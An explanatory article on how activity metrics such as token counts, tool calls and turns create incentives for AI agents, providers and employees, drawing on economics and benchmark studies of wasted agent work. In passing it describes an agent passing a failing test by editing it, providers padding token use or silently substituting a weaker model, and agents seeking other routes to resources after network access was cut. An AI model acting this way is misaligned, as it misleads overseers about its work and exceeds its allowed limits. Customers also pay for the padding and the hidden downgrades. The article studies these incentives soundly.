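# Activity metrics as incentives for AI agents and the people who run them

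## What is counted, and who is rewarded for it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The software that runs the agent tracks how much text the model has processed, how many tools it has called, and how many tasks it has marked complete. These counts are called activity metrics. They measure what the agent consumed or did, but not how good the result was.

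Engineers use activity metrics to find faults, and finance departments use them to check bills. The metrics become a concern when someone's income or standing depends on them. *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), an IBM explainer, describes companies that pushed staff to use as much AI as they could and treated the amount used as a sign of productivity. People who want to raise a count may change how they work, and the count may then no longer describe the work accurately. Evidence is needed to tell whether this happens with AI agents, and who is affected, but it helps to know first what the metrics count.

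### How an agent works through a task

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To have it carry out tasks, developers wrap it in a harness, software that supplies the model's tools, keeps its context (all the text it is given) and calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a request to run something outside the model, such as a search, a file read or a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call.

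Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, taken here to be a website's login code. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth and last turn, it calls no tools and reports that it has fixed the bug. Each turn here is one round trip between the model and its tools. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's request and the agent's answer, so "number of turns" may not mean the same thing from one company to the next.

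Models read and write in tokens, units of about four characters of English. The harness sends input tokens, the model writes back output tokens, and a provider (the company that sells access to the model or agent) commonly charges for both. In the login case the harness called the model four times, and each time it had to send the instructions, the request, and every earlier tool call and result, because the model keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface as stateless, though a newer beta option lets the server keep the conversation so that the customer's software sends only the new messages. OpenAI has a similar option but still bills for all the earlier input tokens in the conversation, according to its documentation.

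Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context and each turn adds 1,000. The first call sends 5,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the third 7,000, so the total over N turns is 5,000 × N + 1,000 × N(N − 1)/2. Ten turns use 95,000 input tokens and twenty use 290,000, so doubling the turns roughly triples the input bill.

| Turns | Different text sent (tokens) | Input tokens billed, no discount | Full-price equivalent if repeated text costs a tenth |
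|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 26,000 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 95,000 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 290,000 | 50,600 |
| 40 | 44,000 | 980,000 | 137,600 |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that caching cuts the price of repeated text by 90%. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so the provider can reuse earlier computation and charge less for that part. Even with this discount, going from ten turns to twenty more than doubles the cost. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary. The prompt then starts growing again from a shorter length.

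Input tokens also far outnumber output tokens in real usage. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on real software bugs and found that input tokens dominated the cost even with caching. A large token count therefore consists mostly of text the model has re-read. This re-reading also makes small early choices expensive. A needless file read that adds 1,000 tokens on the first turn of a twenty-turn run adds 19,000 input tokens to the bill by the end, before any discount.

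### Resources, activity, output and outcome

People who talk about how much an agent "did" often slide between four different things. The login bug keeps them apart.

| Level | What it counts | In the login case |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | Tokens, computing time, money | 26,000 input tokens, on the figures above |
| Activity | Turns, tool calls, tasks marked complete | Four turns, five tool calls, one task marked complete |
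| Output | Things produced | An edited file |
| Outcome | A result the principal values, confirmed by someone or something other than the party being rewarded | Customers can log in again, and nothing else has broken |

The principal is whoever delegates the work and pays for it, here the owner of the website. Each row of the table is closer to what the owner wanted than the row above it, but harder to measure. The bill already lists token counts, while finding out whether customers can log in requires a check that the agent does not control, and perhaps a few weeks of waiting.

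"Tasks marked complete" is the entry most likely to mislead, because it sounds like an outcome. Anthropic's documentation defines the run status "success" as the model having finished the task normally, as opposed to the run crashing or hitting a spending limit. A run in which the agent misread the problem and reported a fix that did not work would get the same status. The passing tests are better evidence if someone else wrote them and the agent did not change them, since an agent can also make a failing test pass by editing it.

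Measures of output are also incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues measured output in commits, the saved changes that programmers make to a shared body of code, and they acknowledge that commits don't capture code quality or work such as review and design. An agent that read the login code and correctly reported that the fault was in a server setting would have served the owner well without producing a commit.

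### Where a count becomes a target

An activity count can become a target in a model's reward or instructions, on the provider's bill, or on the scorecard of an employee, team or firm. Different people gain from a higher count in each case.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rates each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the rule gives credit for tool calls, training will tend to produce more of them, needed or not. An operator (the firm, team or employee that deploys the agent and answers for its work) can create a milder version of the same pressure without training, by telling the agent in the prompt to run at least ten searches before it answers. In the training case, the extra calls raise a score but don't directly earn anyone money, and the developer who rewarded them may only have wanted an agent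 that checks its work.

A provider that charges by the token earns more when an agent takes twenty turns to fix a bug than when it takes ten. Often the same company trains the model and writes the harness, so it can influence how long the replies are, how much text each tool returns and how readily the agent stops. This gives the company an opportunity to increase billable usage, but doesn't show that it does so. Long runs also tie up the provider's hardware and give customers a reason to leave, and Bolin's account of Codex largely describes engineers trying to reduce the computing needed to process repeated context. Under a flat monthly subscription, the incentive reverses because the provider bears the cost of every extra token.

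When a scorecard tracks AI use, the employee can gain a better rank or a safer job, the manager gains evidence that the team has adopted AI, and the firm gains something to tell its investors. The best-known example is the staff leaderboard of token use. Suppliers gain too. Bergmann points out that many of the loudest advocates of heavy use stood to profit from it, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Bergmann adds, fairly, that having an interest in a claim does not make someone insincere.

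Usage-based billing and employee rankings can also reward the same activity. An employee who leaves an agent running overnight to climb a ranking raises the provider's revenue, and the employer pays for the usage.

### Goodhart's law and the lines-of-code precedent

The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. Most people quote the wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had degree results in mind. As an upper second-class degree becomes the expected result, it reveals less about any one student.

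A count can track something valuable as long as nobody has a reason to raise the count itself. Once people do, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which is seldom to produce more of what is valuable. Goodhart's law assumes that the measure was good at first. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this for tokens because token spending at JetBrains was a weak guide to what engineers produced, even though the company had set no spending target.

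By the late 1960s, it was routine to measure programmers by the lines of code they wrote per month, and the quality of programs by defects per thousand lines, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area*, a 1999 history from Queen Mary University of London. Lines of code were an attractive measure because they were easy to count. Much programming was then done on punched cards, usually with one line on each card.

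Line counts were also easy to inflate. A programmer can spread one instruction over four lines, or copy a block of code where a short reference to the original would do. The measure also penalised good work. In 1982, managers at Apple asked programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics code to be six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he reported a total of minus 2,000. Within weeks, his managers no longer required the report from him. Steve Ballmer, later the chief executive of Microsoft, recalled that IBM wanted to base payment for the two companies' joint software on thousands of lines of code. He said Microsoft objected that it should not earn less because a developer did the job in 4,000 lines instead of 20,000.

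These are anecdotes, and good ones tend to get retold. *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012) offers firmer evidence from a consulting study of one telephone switching system in versions written in ten programming languages. The version in assembly language, which spells out each small step for the machine, took about 782 months of staff time. The version in Smalltalk, a much more compact language, took about 195. Yet the assembly programmers ranked first in lines per month, with 480, and the Smalltalk programmers ranked last, with 162. Jones has long advocated a rival measure, function points, which sizes a program by what it does for its users, but the result does not depend on that measure, because the system was the same and one version took four times the labour. Managers at the telecommunications company had resisted the newer languages because their own figures made the old ones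 look more productive, so the measure pushed the company towards a worse decision without anyone needing to cheat.

In Jones's second example, a C program has 2,000 lines and 65 defects, while its Java equivalent has 1,000 lines and 50 defects. The C version has more defects but looks better per thousand lines, at 32.5 defects against 50. Any rate that divides by activity can mislead in this way. If an agent makes more tool calls but the same number of errors, its errors per hundred tool calls will fall.

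Critics had recognised the measure's drawbacks by the mid-1970s, but it lasted, partly because it was cheap to collect and software could do the counting. It also helped with planning. Agarwal and colleagues note that a program's size correlates closely enough with the effort of writing it to support models that forecast costs. Because the measure was sound for planning projects, it remained available to managers who wanted to judge people with it.

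Token counts are a worse measure of productivity than lines of code. A line of code is at least an output, part of the product, and a colleague can read it and ask why it is there. A token count measures an input, like the fuel a delivery van burns. The same login fix can take more or fewer tokens depending on the model, the harness and the effort setting. Anthropic's software has five effort levels, from "low" to "max", and lower levels use fewer tokens per turn.

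Token counts are also easier to pad than line counts. An employee had to type the extra lines, but an agent can use extra tokens while its operator is away. The padding is harder to spot, because providers do not share the content of sessions by default and the employer usually sees only the total. Padded tokens also cost money, which goes to the provider.

### Three explanations for the same number

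Suppose an agent spends forty turns on a login bug that took another run four. This could happen for three reasons, and the bill would look the same for each. The bug may have been hard, appearing only for some customers, so that the agent had to rule out a dozen causes before it found the right one. The agent may have been inefficient, opening the same file again and again, which costs money and helps no one. Or the count may be high because a person or a scoring rule rewarded a high count.

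The amount of activity alone doesn't show whether it reflects hard work, inefficiency or a response to an incentive. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task could differ by up to thirty times in total tokens, even though nothing in their set-up gave credit for a long run. To separate hard work from inefficiency, researchers have to look inside the run, or repeat the task and see whether the longer attempts succeed more often. To separate inefficiency from a response to the incentive, they have to keep the work the same and change the reward. They could compare one model with and without credit for tool calls, one provider under two ways of charging, or one group of employees before and after their employer starts to rank them.

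## What economic theory predicts when activity is paid for

Economists have long studied what happens when the same work is paid for in different ways. They assume that everyone involved looks after their own income and costs, specify what each party can see, and work out how much gets done under each payment method. They developed the theory with insurers, employees and contractors in mind. It transfers most easily to companies that sell AI agents, because those companies also have income and costs.

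### Moral hazard

The owner of a website who hires someone to fix a login bug can see whether customers can log in again, but not how carefully the hired party looked for the cause. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when the hired party's actions are hidden and its pay does not match the principal's interest. (Economists call the hired party the "agent", which is confusing when an AI agent does the work.)

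Bengt Holmström gave the standard analysis in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). The principal, or hiring party, cannot pay for effort that nobody can see, so pay has to depend on results. Results also depend on luck, and a hired party that dislikes risk wants extra money for bearing it. The principal therefore does best by tying enough pay to results to encourage effort, but not so much that compensating the hired party for risk becomes too expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes a current case, in which OpenAI bears the risk of failure by charging only for completed work. A vendor less sure of its success rate has to charge more for each success to make up for the failures.

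Holmström also proved that an extra measurement can improve the contract if it carries information about effort that the result does not. A token count can carry such information. If two AI agents both failed to fix the login bug, and one used 200 tokens and the other 20,000, the owner learns something about which of them made a serious attempt. But in Holmström's model the hired party can affect the measurement only by working more or less hard. A provider can also pad a token count, so the proof doesn't establish that paying for tokens would improve the contract.

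A principal cannot see how much effort an agent makes, and may also be unable to see which model does the work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI service to summarise medical records. The service can pass the request to a cheaper, weaker model, and the user has no direct way to tell.

### Strong pay for an imperfect measure

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when these parts compete for the hired party's time, raising the pay for the measured part draws effort away from the unmeasured part. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking. If the neglected part matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus,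 even when the principal can measure the other part perfectly.

The result depends on time being scarce, so it applies better to employees than to AI agents. An engineer who spends the afternoon keeping agents busy has less time to check their work. But an agent rewarded for tool calls can make ten unnecessary ones and still diagnose the bug well, unless the results take up too much of its context or the run reaches a spending limit.

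A measure can also mislead when a job has only one part. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), George Baker argued that a measure is safe to pay for only if the extra effort that raises it also raises the principal's results. A measure can rise and fall with those results and still not meet this condition. For example, engineers who use the most tokens might well produce the most because they have the most work to do, but paying for tokens would not give anyone else more useful work. Baker concluded that the less closely effort's effect on the measure matches its effect on the results, the weaker the pay incentive should be.

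Paying for a count can still work well when the count is close to the outcome. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, as it switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by about 44%. Roughly half of that came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from a change in who took the job and stayed. When a customer reported a faulty installation, Safelite could trace it to the installer, who had to redo the work unpaid, but a token count has no comparable check on quality.

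### A model of the token budget

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply this theory to large language models (LLMs). In their model, a principal hands a task to a hired party, which chooses how many tokens to spend on it. The principal sees only the quality of the result, expressed as the percentage of answers that are correct. With x tokens, quality is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

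Here M is the highest quality the model can reach and k sets how quickly it gets there. The first tokens help a lot and later ones help less and less.

The hired party receives a share α of the value of the result and pays c for each token, with c in the same units as quality. Its gain is αq − cx. It keeps adding tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens when αMke^(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives its best budget:

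x* = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

If the share is below c/(Mk), even the first token costs more than it brings in, and the hired party does nothing.

The principal can anticipate the hired party's response when setting the share, α. A larger share leads to better work but leaves the principal with a smaller fraction of its value. When the hired party chooses the budget that is best for itself, quality is M − c/(αk), and the principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of it. If only one model is available, the principal keeps the most when α = √(c/(Mk)).

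With M = 80, k = 0.001 and c = 0.004, a thousand tokens cost as much as four points of quality are worth. The efficient budget maximizes the value of the result minus the cost of computing, regardless of who gets the money. It is about 3,000 tokens, the same as the formula gives for α = 1.

| Arrangement | Tokens | Quality | Computing cost | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient budget | 3,000 | 76 | 12 | 64 |
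| Margin on every token, limit of 10,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Hired party gets half the value | 2,300 | 72 | 9 | 63 |
| Principal's best share, about 22% | 1,500 | 62 | 6 | 56 |

A party that earns a margin on every token has no reason to stop before its limit. At 10,000 tokens, it has used 3.3 times the efficient budget. The extra tokens raise quality by four points but cost seven times what those points are worth.

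Outcome pay has the opposite problem. The hired party stops too early because it bears the full cost of each token but receives only part of the benefit. With half the value, it stops at 2,300 tokens. A larger share would produce better work, but the principal does not want to offer it because it would keep less. The principal keeps about 48 points of value at a 22% share and only 36 at 50%. A 100% share would lead the hired party to spend the efficient amount, but would leave the principal with nothing unless the hired party paid for the job in advance.

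In this example, the principal's best outcome contract wastes much less than payment by the token, but that depends on the token limit. With a limit of 4,000, payment by the token would give a quality of 78.5 at a cost of 16, a better total than the 22% share. The two are about equal at a limit of 5,900. A firm that pays by the token and sets sensible limits may therefore lose less than one that pays for outcomes but offers too little.

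### Choosing between a cheap and a strong model

The hired party in Sreenivas and Larson's model also chooses which AI model to use. It works out the best token budget for each and picks the one that would gain it more. A cheap model usually becomes worth using at a lower share of the value than a strong one. As the share rises, the strong model's extra quality becomes worth more to the hired party, which switches to the strong model at some threshold.

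Suppose the model above is the cheap one, and a strong model has a ceiling of 95, the same k and twice the cost per token. The strong model is more efficient, with a best total of 67 against 64, but the hired party switches to it only when their share of the value reaches about 69%. At that share the principal would keep 26 points of value, compared with 48 from the cheap model at a 22% share, so a principal who understood this would choose the cheap model.

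Token use falls from about 2,600 to 2,100 at the switch, while quality rises from 74 to 83. Someone who judged effort by token count would conclude that the hired party had started doing less.

Many reasoning models also produce a lot of text before they reach an answer. Sreenivas and Larson call these burn-in tokens and estimate that one small DeepSeek model produces about 1,000 of them on mathematics problems. They act as a fixed cost. Adding 1,000 of them to the cheap model in the example would raise the smallest share the hired party could accept from 5% to about 16%. A low success fee can therefore rule out models that need to reason before they answer.

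### Flat fees and too little work

Under a flat subscription, extra tokens add to the provider's costs but not its revenue, so its most profitable budget for any single task is zero. It spends more only to avoid losing the subscriber. Suppose that, in the example, subscribers cancel when quality falls below 50. The provider then spends about 980 tokens, just enough to keep them. Another 2,000 tokens would add 26 points of quality at a cost worth 8 points, but the provider would be paying for a benefit that goes only to the subscriber.

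Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see signs of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users complained that it had become worse at complex engineering work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed this to two design changes. The model now set its own thinking time, and the default effort level was in the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that both changes saved Anthropic money. That fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of a motive, because the changes also shortened waiting times and would have reduced Anthropic's income from customers who paid by the token.

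Feng and Stiller (2026) directly compared the two ways of charging in *Who Pays for Thinking?*. They measured a service that makes either one or eight attempts at a programming problem, tests the attempts, and delivers the first that passes. The customer pays for the text of every attempt under metered pricing, including undelivered ones, but pays one amount per request under fixed pricing. They set the fixed price so that the average charge was the same under both.

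When the service handled one problem at a time, going from one attempt to eight multiplied the metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7, but the computing cost by only 1.3 to 2.0, because the hardware generates the eight attempts together. Feng and Stiller then calculated whether one attempt or eight would earn more if the company selling the model split the revenue equally with the cloud company running it. For both versions of the model Qwen3.8, eight attempts earned more under metered pricing, while one attempt earned more under fixed pricing, apart from a tie in one repetition. For the older Qwen3.5, neither pricing method produced a service that both companies would agree to supply.

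Making eight attempts at a problem can be useful work rather than padding. In one set of 106 problems, going from one attempt to eight raised correct answers from 50 to 69 and wrong answers from 8 to 16. If a wrong answer costs the customer a dollar and waiting costs nothing, the extra attempts are worth their cost once a correct answer is worth about 52 cents. Metered pricing gives the better result above that value, while fixed pricing does below it if customers would buy the service either way.

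Feng and Stiller also qualify the usual argument that a flat fee gives a company a reason to cut back, which they say holds only if that company pays for the computing. When the cloud company pays for all of it, the company selling the model earns the same from one attempt as from eight, and the theory does not predict which it will choose.

### Whether competition stops padding

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows why padding may persist even when customers who suspect it can switch providers. In its example, two providers can each answer with little computing or a lot, and both charge 25% more than their costs. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

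| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Customer's gain | Profit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The customer prefers the first provider whichever mode it uses, so the first provider uses the high mode. Compared with the low mode, its profit quadruples, the customer's gain halves, and together they are 35 cents worse off. The customer is not deceived and does get more accurate answers, but pays more for the improvement than it is worth.

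Competition still limits padding. If the second provider could offer the customer a gain of 60 cents, the first would have to return to its low mode or lose the sale. But a provider has to beat only its nearest rival, so it can keep padding as long as its offer is still better. Using the measured accuracy of several openly available models, Artola Velasco and colleagues calculated that charging for computing could make a market up to 19% inefficient. Their result assumes that a provider makes more profit per request when it uses more computing, which would not be true if the price of a token only covered its cost.

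Reputation works only if customers can recognise padding, which is hard even when providers report every count truthfully, because token counts are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task can differ thirtyfold. If the standard deviation of token counts equals their average, a customer would need about 1,600 comparable runs from each of two providers to detect 10% padding reliably (80% power at the 5% level). A large firm may have that many runs, but a small one will probably notice only gross excess.

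The chance of future business also helps sustain effort, but this too depends on checking. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, analysed a long relationship between a principal and one AI agent. High effort can last if future dealings matter enough to the hired party, and they need to matter less when verification is better.

A customer's freedom to leave early can make the incentive problem worse. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a contract that pays only if every task succeeds. If the contract never ended early, it would be the cheapest way to secure good work. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider always ends with a failure and no payment, so it has no reason to run the expensive model.

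Payment for each success creates a different problem when the customer wants only one success. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the one with the lowest expected cost per success. Velasevic and colleagues compared two Claude models on a public benchmark for agents. The stronger one succeeded 1.22 times as often but cost about 3.4 times as much, which makes each success about 2.8 times as expensive. The provider would therefore choose the weaker model and make more attempts. That is a sensible saving unless the customer has to wait for the failed attempts, check them or repair the damage, in which case the provider saves money by leaving the customer with delays and extra work.

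Letting customers control the token budget may protect them better than letting them leave. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and a user who can accept the default, choose another amount or go without the service. With the earlier numbers and a price 25% above cost, a customer who chose the budget would stop at about 2,800 tokens and get a quality of 75, very close to the efficient result. To do this, the customer must know roughly how quality rises with tokens. Bai and colleagues found that agents' token use varies widely between tasks and runs, and concluded that even predicting it is fundamentally hard.

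### From prices to behaviour

These results describe what a hired party would do if it pursued income and understood its options. They cannot establish that real companies or models behave this way. An AI agent does not receive the payment, so for a price to affect its behaviour, someone at the provider has to respond by changing the model's training, default settings or harness, and that change has to alter what the agent does. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume that agents will come to share their providers' financial goals, either by design or through training. They call this a plausible and useful model, which is fair, but nobody has yet tested the assumption properly.

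The shape of the quality curve is uncertain too. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to six small models on two sets of exam-style questions, and it matched closely. But they ran each question once and counted, for every budget, the share of questions the model had answered correctly within it. That share cannot fall as the budget grows, so it could not have shown a model changing a right answer to a wrong one. Bai and colleagues found that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates on real software bugs. If quality levels off early or falls, paying by the token wastes more than the worked example suggests. The economic model also assumes that checking quality is free, which it often isn't; *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) covers contracts for that case.

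Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a hired party could find the predicted choices by trial and error. They used a learning algorithm that tried different models and budgets to maximise its payoff from the contract. For one pair of Llama models on mathematics problems, the algorithm came close to the theory's prediction, switching to the stronger model at a share of 0.41 rather than 0.37. When they instead asked a more capable language model to make the choices, it generally picked the right model but not the right token budget.

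Su's experiment bears more directly on whether language models respond to incentives. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, Su compared the effect of describing incentives in the prompt with the effect of changing the agent's resources. The wording had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62; chance alone would often produce a difference that large). Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Telling an agent about a reward is a much weaker intervention than training it on one, and Su measured success, not the length of the runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained to earn credit for activity would produce more of it.

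## How much of an agent's work is unnecessary

Judging whether an incentive causes an agent's unnecessary work requires knowing how much unnecessary work agents do without that incentive. Researchers have measured this on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring success. Nobody in these experiments earned money or rank from token use, and the agents' instructions gave no credit for activity.

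Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* They recorded runs by six models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on customer service, software repair and general tool use. They count text as waste if removing it would leave all the useful work in place. After reading a sample of runs, they identified four patterns of waste.

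| Pattern | What it is | How it might look in the login case |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeating information that is already in the context | Copying out the bug report before each step |
| Duplicate fetching | Calling a tool again for information that has not changed | Reading auth.ts a second time when nobody has edited it |
| Padding | Text that does nothing for the task | Announcing a test run just before starting it |
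| Detour | Exploration that was reasonable when tried and turned out not to be needed | Investigating the database when the fault is in the login code |

Restating, duplicate fetching and padding are strict waste because the agent could have left them out at the time, whereas a detour looks unnecessary only in hindsight. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, defines redundancy more narrowly, judging each action by what the agent could have known beforehand. A sensible search that finds nothing therefore does not count as redundant.

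Zeng and colleagues used a language model to find waste in thousands of pages of text. The model reads each whole run in order, without being told whether it succeeded, and quotes verbatim every passage that could be cut. Software then searches the original for each quotation, to catch any the model made up, and counts the tokens that would be removed.

The judge's instructions distinguish restating a rule from applying it. An airline agent that copies out the rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable is restating it. If the agent says that this booking is basic economy and therefore not refundable, it has applied the rule to a fact, and the conclusion stays. Under the same instructions, running a test again after an edit is useful because the old result no longer holds, but reading an unedited file again is not.

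### Testing the judge by deletion

Zeng and colleagues tested the judge by deleting the text it had marked and checking whether the agent did worse. They did this only with Moonshot's Kimi-K3, because it was the only one of the six models that exposed all its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts.

In one test, they took a recorded run, deleted the strict waste up to a certain point, and let the agent continue from there. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, the success rate stayed exactly the same whether they did this a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, where the agent must first work out which of many unfamiliar tools to use, deleting the waste after the second or third turn also made little difference.

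The exception was deletion after the first turn on MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. If the deletion had no effect, a result that lopsided would come up about once in 250 tries. The deleted text had a median length of only 111 tokens, but it was nearly half of what the model had written so far. Perhaps repeating the request helps a model plan an unfamiliar task, a benefit that a judge looking for repetition would miss.

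Another test measured whether removing the marked text changed the agent's next action. The model continued from the same point 16 times with the text and 16 times without it. On SWE-bench Verified, its choice of action changed significantly in 3.0% of turns. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance threshold used, although pooling all the turns revealed a very small shift. On MCP-Atlas, the figure was 10.5%. Deleting all the earlier reasoning significantly changed the choice in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

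In the most demanding test, the judge deleted repetition and padding from the reasoning at each turn while the agent was working, and the model chose its action again from what remained.

| Reasoning deleted during the run | Share deleted, SWE-bench Verified | Success | Share deleted, MCP-Atlas | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
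| All | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

The last row shows that reasoning mattered on these tasks, so the small changes in the middle row are good evidence that the judge mostly picked text the agent didn't need later. They are weaker evidence that the model could have skipped writing that text, because Kimi-K3 wrote the surviving sentences while the deleted ones were still in its context, and may have needed them to do so. The procedure also saved no money on generating the deleted text, since the judge removed it only after the model had written it.

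### How much waste there is

Across all runs, the judge marked about 18% of output tokens as waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another needed to solve the task.

Detours made up most of the waste for almost every model, but the deletion tests did not cover them. The 18% therefore depends mainly on the judge's view in hindsight of which explorations the agent needed. It also leaves out text the judge could not see, because the Claude models do not show their reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro provides only a summary.

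Studies that count tool calls or their results give higher figures. In *CARE-PO* (2026), which is about training agents to make fewer calls, a judge marked 61% of a small model's tool calls as removable, including calls that the agent could have merged with a neighbouring one. Runs with repeated calls gave a wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 42% for runs with calls that added no new information, though many runs had both. The agent may have repeated calls because it was already stuck, so the repetition may not have caused the wrong answers. In *TraceLite* (2026), about 42% of the tool results in runs by GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with another result from the same run. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because an agent that edits a file and reads it again will see mostly the same text.

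Longer runs did not reliably contain a larger share of waste. Zeng and colleagues compared waste with the amount of context and the number of turns, and found that the relationship was positive on some benchmarks and negative on others. Waste varied more between benchmarks than between models, and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas.

### Loops and faulty harnesses

Some unnecessary work comes from the harness, the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 in five harnesses on the same tasks at the same effort level, and the model wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. On SWE-bench Verified, three of the harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI) started the command line in the wrong Python environment, so import commands failed, and in many runs the agent kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also rejected a command time limit that it had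 offered the model, so the model had to make the call again.

Changing the harness did not remove all the waste. Kimi-K3 often wrote out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix, then abandoned it. It did this at nearly the same rate in every harness on SWE-bench Verified and hardly ever on MCP-Atlas, so the behavior seems to come from the model and the type of task.

A few runs can account for most of the activity. When Kimi-K3 ran in the OpenHands harness on MCP-Atlas, about 10% of the runs contained 73% of the turns. These runs averaged about 24 times as many turns as the rest. Because the harness resends the growing history on every turn, they may well have used an even larger share of the input tokens.

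In one run reported in *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on 3D scenes, the agent hit twelve tool errors, checked its work thirteen times and used all 80 of its permitted steps without correctly identifying a single movable object. Another agent identified all of them and stopped after 19 steps. A third stopped after eight steps without checking anything and got every direction of movement wrong. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a low step count can also mean poor work.

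Zeng and colleagues then cut off the agents' internet access. The agents often kept trying to install software or looked for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. They produced considerably more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered many of the retries reasonable when taken individually. The method therefore undercounts waste when an agent is attempting something impossible. *LAMB* has a separate category, the failed retry, for when an agent tries again without addressing why it failed. A harness could also stop a run when it detects that there is no network.

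Harness design can change the cost of a task a lot without changing the results much. In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 22 business tasks, first in the software company Writer's old harness and then in its new one. Average use fell from 14,200 to 8,800 tokens per task and cost fell by 41%, while the quality score went from 0.78 to 0.81, too small a difference to mean much with 22 tasks. Writer was testing its own product, and the old harness was easy to beat because it sent a very long set of instructions again on every turn and read tool calls out of ordinary text. Still, customers of the old version had been paying for tokens their tasks did not need, due to a design they could not control.

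### When extra tokens stop helping

Text can be useful by the judge's standard and still make no difference to the result. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four effort settings. Turning reasoning on at the low setting slightly improved success and used 1.48 million fewer tokens in total, because the model wrote far more in its replies and tool calls with reasoning off. Going from low to high used 0.99 million more tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million with no measurable improvement.

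On tasks that the model solved at both high and maximum effort, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The model mostly took a longer route to the same answer, and each step looked reasonable. An audit that searched only for removable text would find almost nothing wrong with making maximum effort the default, even though this would raise customers' costs on these tasks by 62%.

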